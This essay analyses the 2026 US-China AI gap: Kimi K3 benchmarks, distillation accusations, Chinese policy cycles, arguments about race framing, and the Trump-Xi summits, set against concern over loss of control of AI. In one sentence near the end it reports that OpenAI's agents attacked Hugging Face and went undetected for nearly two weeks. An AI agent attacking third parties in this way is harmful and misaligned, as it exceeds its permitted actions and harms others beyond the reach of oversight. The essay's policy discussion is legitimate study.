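Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites and apps. It was 95 days behind overall by Raschka's method. It did much worse at hacking, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed a week later. The British and American testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

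K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that scored 53. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

Chinese companies keep some strong models closed, and American companies release some open-weight ones. Many reports still treat "Chinese" and "open-weight" as the same category because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The lag for a single model can also differ between the two categories. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind as an open-weight model when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but 52 days behind as a Chinese model, because people could already use it through Moonshot's own service 12 days earlier.

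| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | One Chinese model, V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models, hacking only | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
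| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that the British institute measured for most of 2025. Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models changed little from the three-month lag it estimated in October 2025.

The same lag in months can also represent a larger gap in capability. Zvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was probably six months behind, but that "the months are denser now" because models were improving faster. All these estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the estimates cannot show how far apart the two countries' best systems are.

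### The distillation dispute

American officials attribute much of China's progress to distillation. David Sacks accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025. Just Security reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

On 8 September three American security agencies accused these companies and three others, Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu, of "industrial-scale" distillation. CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

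China's embassy in Washington had already dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Companies do use it widely, and DeepSeek's licence lets anyone distil R1, but the American complaint was about fake accounts and violations of terms of service. Moonshot said K3's gains came from its original design, which could be true even if the company also trained K3 on Claude's answers.

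If distillation explains most of China's progress, the gap could stay small without closing. A company can cheaply copy what an American model already does, but copying alone will not take it much further. The gap should then widen if American companies stop the copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted something similar in April. Distillation would also weaken the export controls, because it lets Chinese developers build on work that Americans did with better chips.

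Events that autumn partly tested whether Chinese companies depended on distillation. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *After Two Months of Silence, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face for Chinese Models?*, wrote that Chinese companies released no flagship model for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Many people concluded that the companies could not progress without copying. She Zongming thought K3.1 Pro refuted this. The model is some evidence against the idea, but *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) noted that it was a further-trained version of K3, and outsiders do not know what data Moonshot used. Reuters's sources also disagreed about how much distillation mattered. An American official called it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered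 it one of several.

Just Security concluded that DeepSeek's apparent efficiency in January 2025 "did not rest on engineering alone". V3 may well have learned from answers produced by OpenAI's models. But R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions, so such distillation is unlikely to explain everything that impressed people about R1.

### Who is winning?

Each strong Chinese release restarted the argument R1 had begun about how far Chinese AI lagged behind American AI. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. Zvi told readers not to get carried away.

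Chinese opinion was just as changeable. By October, after two quiet months, people were asking whether Chinese models were finished. She Zongming then announced "China is back", in English, in response to K3.1 Pro.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) observed that the gap between open and closed models "resets every release cycle". Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index in October. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The gap grew because Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a stronger model in those six weeks.

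## How analysts judged the effect on concern in the two countries

The gap in concern is harder to measure than the capability gap because there is no standard test of how much officials worry about losing control of AI. Analysts have looked for patterns in China's past policy, compared how different groups talked about DeepSeek, and debated how racing affects safety. Several think that race framing is dangerous and has outlasted R1. None has shown that R1 made elites in either country less worried about loss of control.

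### Confidence and control in Beijing

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) offers the most developed theory of how R1 would affect Chinese policy. It expands Sheehan's suggestion from that January into a history of four eras. In their account, China's leaders always want both economic growth and political control. They loosen the rules to let companies grow when they think the country is behind in technology, and tighten them again when they feel strong.

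| Era | China's view of its own AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead, for example in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI, a national AI law delayed |
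| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Strong again, after R1 | Weak | Not yet clear |

The rules on generative AI show how the loosening worked. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and output, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars published objections, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, issued that July, was much milder, and the economic planning ministry was its second signatory.

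DeepSeek broke the pattern because it restored China's confidence while the economy stayed weak. Confidence gave Beijing a reason to tighten its rules, but slow growth gave it a reason to loosen them. Singer and Sheehan therefore predicted only that Beijing might impose more control if the economy improved.

This situation may have been less new than the Carnegie Endowment researchers thought. By their account, the economy was growing well between 2017 and 2020, but China still saw itself as catching up and the rules stayed loose. The loose rules fit China's low confidence rather than its strong growth. If confidence matters more, the rules should have tightened after R1 despite the weak economy, but three completed eras are too few to tell which cause matters more. The researchers also offered another explanation for the easing before 2025, which was that a chatbot answers one person at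 a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan threatens the Party less than a social media post that millions of people see.

The theory uses "control" to mean the Party's hold over companies and information, so it has less to do with loss of human control over AI than the word suggests. The two main regulations of the Crackdown Era both dealt with what people see online. According to Singer and Sheehan, senior Chinese experts close to the government began to speak about loss of human control during the Catch-Up Era, when China felt behind. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration in those years. Concern about this danger therefore grew while confidence was low and kept growing after R1 restored confidence. Its main causes probably lie outside the cycle, perhaps in more capable models and contact with foreign scientists.

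Singer and Sheehan described the safety of the most advanced models as "a rising concern" after R1. They cited Xi's April 2025 speech, the Chinese companies' safety commitments and the launch of CnAISDA as evidence. The commitments and the work towards CnAISDA dated from 2024, so only the speech could have been a response to R1.

They also thought DeepSeek's success might hurt, because it could draw closer attention from the Party. Chinese developers had been fairly free to set their own policies on advanced AI safety, and that attention might make them reluctant to depart from what officials seemed to want. DeepSeek's later conduct does not fit this fear well. In 2026 it paid for a public assessment of loss-of-control risks, even though it was the most closely watched AI company in China.

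### What officials and the public saw in DeepSeek

Liu and Widder approached the question through language. They compared four collections of texts about DeepSeek from the months after R1's release: American government documents, articles on Xinhua's website, discussions on Reddit, and discussions on Zhihu. They sorted the material into three themes, each of which ties a physical thing to a political story. Sovereignty is about chips, scale is about data centres, and openness is about files of model weights. For the Nvidia chips that trained R1, they found these dominant readings:

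| | Officials and state media | Public online |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | Continued dependence on Nvidia's software |

Officials in the two countries interpreted the chip in contradictory ways, but both sides treated it as a measure of national strength. The two publics were more interested in money and engineering. On this evidence, race framing was stronger among elites than among ordinary enthusiasts.

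Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race keeps itself going, because governments cite the race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite the results as proof that the race exists. American export controls led Nvidia to make the weaker H800 chip, DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials took this as a reason for stricter controls. R1 seemed to show that a company could do more with less computing power, yet American officials treated efficient Chinese models as a reason to produce more energy and build data centres faster.

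The analysts go too far when they conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Chinese and American companies do compete for the same customers, and it is possible to measure how many months one trails another. The comparison better supports the narrower claim that officials chose to see R1 as a move in a national contest when they could have interpreted it differently.

None of the three themes is about whether people can keep control of AI. The speeches and articles of early 2025 also left this out, but its absence from the themes is weak evidence that concern fell. A study of dominant interpretations will miss a worry that only a minority expressed. This one also starts after R1 appeared, so it cannot show what the same groups had said before.

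In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) used software to find the topics and emotions in 20,037 posts on AI ethics from the Chinese social media platform Weibo, dated August 2023 to January 2025. Official and other institutional accounts mostly promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users often turned to satire. The sample ends in the month DeepSeek released R1, so it provides a baseline but almost no later posts to compare with it.

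### The case against race framing

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examined the argument that Sacks had made about Biden's order and that many others have made since. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than any safety rule could. He does not ask whether a race exists. He asks whether dropping the rules would help a country that is in one, which would require three things to be true:

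1. The leader can keep its lead long enough to benefit from it.
2. Safety rules slow companies down a lot.
3. The extra speed makes the country safer than the lost oversight would have.

Abiri rejects all three. He answers the first by citing a finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But the number of months by which Chinese systems trail American ones has not closed since R1. Each American advantage disappears quickly, but American companies have so far kept producing new ones.

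On the second point, much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, which one review found had only small effects on competitiveness. A requirement to test models might also have a small effect, but a rule that stopped training for a year would have a larger one.

Abiri's third point is his strongest on loss of control, because a lead over China does not protect a country from its own models. He warns that countries racing to build AGI will end up using systems they cannot control. But his argument that leads are short-lived also weakens the case for his remedy, strict rules in the United States. If China can match American models within months, those rules will not stop someone from building an uncontrollable system in China. Chinese rules or an agreement would also be needed.

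Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add the danger of war in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see three risks in racing towards superintelligence. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is that the race might start a war. Governments short of time could hand nuclear decisions to AI, and because AI capabilities can't be counted as planes or missiles can, two countries could go to war with each believing it would win. The third is that each side neglects safety to get ahead, and neither can control the resulting system.

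The first of these risks also applies to a country that refuses to race, since it too can be overtaken. Much therefore depends on what China is trying to do. Rendall and colleagues think that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, an American sprint could provoke the race it was meant to win. The Chinese government's enthusiasm after R1 supports their view, because officials mostly wanted hospitals, factories and local governments to use the models. But Chinese companies do not necessarily share the government's aims. The head of Alibaba has called AGI his company's main objective, according to a Bloomberg headline cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

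Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites among the critics of the arms-race story, called his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Yet in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely, which is one of the main premises of those who want to race. Critics can accept that winning might matter enormously and still think that racing is a bad way to find out whether it does.

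### The case for keeping a lead

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on advanced AI into three "doctrines", which help to explain the American reaction to DeepSeek. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. They think AI would do the research that improves AI, so even a small lead would keep growing, and the leader could use it to build weapons that nobody else could resist. Holders of the extinction doctrine expect equally fast progress but think that people will lose control of the resulting AI. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many jobs without upsetting the world order.

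The first two groups disagree mainly about whether the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it. A politician can therefore take AGI very seriously without mentioning loss of control, as Schumer did in January 2025. R1 gave Americans a reason to think that China might build such systems first, but no particular reason to doubt that whoever built them would be able to control them.

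Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei's essay on DeepSeek and the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as examples of dominance thinking. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal on safety and non-proliferation once it was clear that America would win.

Others, including Amodei by September 2026, want a lead for safety reasons, because a company with a comfortable lead can pause, fix its models and still be first. This works only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety rather than to get further ahead.

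There is some evidence that leaders would. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also slowed his company's development that September. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote. His remark points to a gap in the argument, because Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other as well as China, and keeping chips from Chinese companies does nothing to relieve the pressure between the two American companies.

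### How Chinese commentators heard the warnings

Many Chinese readers took the American calls to slow down as an attempt to contain China. Officials said so openly, and Irene Zhang found the same suspicion even among people who knew American AI researchers well. According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing look for motives in company accounts and opinion polls, and tend to miss how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs. At a research conference in Seoul that summer, she explained Amodei's case for chip controls to a Chinese attendee, who could hardly believe that he had no other motive.

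Chinese technologists were angrier. Zhang writes that they had long assumed their American colleagues wanted much the same things they did, and were now discovering that some of those colleagues saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Commenters largely supported the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu's attack on Anthropic, and several prominent Chinese outlets covered it sympathetically. Some called Amodei's warnings alarmist. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, the news frightened many Americans, but people in China followed it sceptically.

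The gap in concern may therefore have widened in September 2026 among people who follow technology, even as Beijing's official documents gave more space to loss of control. But online comments are a poor sample, and people can distrust Anthropic and still believe in the danger. Chinese state media did report the warnings. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of a Global Times report, published two days before Amodei's plan, on three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

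DeepSeek may have contributed to this distrust. Amodei had used its success to argue for chip controls, and he repeated that demand when he later warned about losing control of AI. Chinese readers could reasonably wonder whether he cared more about the chip controls or the danger. Americans who want China to worry about uncontrollable AI now have to overcome that suspicion first.

Some Chinese scholars were more hopeful about working with the United States. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

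### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, which tested whether framing AI as a race had ruled out cooperation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the first meeting's new channels for dialogue would achieve.

At the second summit, in Washington from 24 to 26 September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. Analysts saw no major breakthrough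 but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from getting worse.

At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again spoke about human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced an understanding on military AI.

| Date | Who | View of the other country | Loss of control? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, before the summit | Trump | Rival: "Whoever wins with AI wins" | Played down the need to slow AI | None |
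| 24 September | Xi | Shares responsibility for managing AI | AI should be "always under human control" | None |
| 26 September | White House | Partner in talks | Unspecified "risks" | Dialogue and incident channel |
| 19 November | Xi | Partner in guarding against AI's risks | AI should always stay under human control | Called for more coordination |
| 19 November | Trump | Partner in "super intelligence" | None reported | Opposed global AI rules |
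| 20 November | Bessent | Source of "dangerous" models | Only in military decisions | Pledge on human involvement |

Xi's wording is the table's clearest reference to loss of control, but it commits China to nothing that anyone could check. He did not say which systems he meant, what companies would have to do, or how either country would know that the other was keeping its word. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump opposed any global regulation that might constrain AI.

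The incident channel is more concrete, but Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also depends on governments finding out about incidents in time. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and until then an American official would have had nothing to report to Beijing.

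The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" can mislead. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, so the talks need not concern systems that outperform people at everything. China seems not to have held strictly to the agreement. In Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Trump talks about "super intelligence" but Xi still talks about "artificial intelligence".

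The military pledge is even vaguer. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that people should take part in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would allow AI to act alone in minor ones. Xinhua's summary doesn't mention a military pledge, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge also had a precedent in November 2024, before R1, when Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings are about who may order an attack, and neither would help people shut down a system that had stopped obeying them.

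The two countries continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new limits as a test of the two countries' improved relations. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he saw no conflict between that and the military pledge. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

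The framing of AI as a race therefore lasted, but it did not prevent talks. The Geneva talks of 2024 had ended without a joint statement, so the two governments had achieved slightly more on AI risk nearly two years after R1 than before it. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) still thought Trump had gained little from the three meetings.

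### What can be attributed to DeepSeek

R1 came out on the day Trump took office, so everything that changed in Washington afterwards followed both events. Timing alone cannot separate them. It helps to ask as well what officials had already planned and what reasons they gave. For the main changes, those tests give the following picture:

| Change | Attention to loss of control | Causes other than R1 | R1's likely part |
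|---|---|---|---|
| End of the American duty to report safety tests, January 2025 | Lower | Republican promise of July 2024 | None, though Sacks used R1 to defend it |
| Attempt to block state AI laws, spring 2025 | Would have been lower | Companies' wish for fewer rules | A supporting argument |
| Launch of CnAISDA, February 2025 | Higher | Work since 2024 | Affected how Fu Ying presented it |
| Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | Slightly higher | Earlier Party calls for oversight | Probably affected the timing |
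| General AI law left out of China's 2025 plan | Probably lower | Earlier delays, weak economy | Unknown |
| Second Chinese safety framework, September 2025 | Higher | Yearly revision | Some, since it cited the kind of progress R1 represented |
| American safety bills, 2026 | Higher | Hugging Face attack, public opinion | Mostly an argument against them |

The missing Chinese law is the hardest case to judge. Singer and Sheehan found that Beijing had already delayed it after ChatGPT, when the government wanted Chinese AI companies to catch up. Leaving it out of the 2025 plan continued that delay, so the omission may not show that new confidence in those companies made the government reluctant to burden them. The omission also went against Singer and Sheehan's theory, which predicted tighter rules.

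Better evidence that DeepSeek reduced attention would follow the same people from before January 2025 to after it. It would also need to measure the share of their statements on AI that mention loss of control, because DeepSeek made everyone talk about AI more. Suppose that a group of legislators made 100 statements on AI in the months before R1, of which 5 mentioned loss of control, and 300 in the months after, of which 9 did:

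$$\frac{5}{100} = 5\% \qquad \frac{9}{300} = 3\%$$

Mentions of AI risk would have nearly doubled while the topic's share of the debate fell by two-fifths. Even then, a researcher would have to separate DeepSeek's effect from the effect of a new president who disliked safety rules.

The existing studies do not allow this comparison, because each covers one side of R1's release or gives only a single picture.

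Another kind of evidence would be an official ending safety work and citing DeepSeek as the reason. Sacks comes closest, but he was defending a decision Trump had already made. Hawley's bill would have ended joint safety research with China, but Congress did not pass it.

Congress's silence about loss of control in early 2025 may not have been a change, since its advisers had already left the subject out of their call for a race to AGI before R1 came out. If DeepSeek did distract Congress from loss of control, it did so for about five months, until the House hearing of June 2025. The interval was shorter in China, where Xi warned the Politburo about AI's risks three months after R1, though he did not name loss of control.
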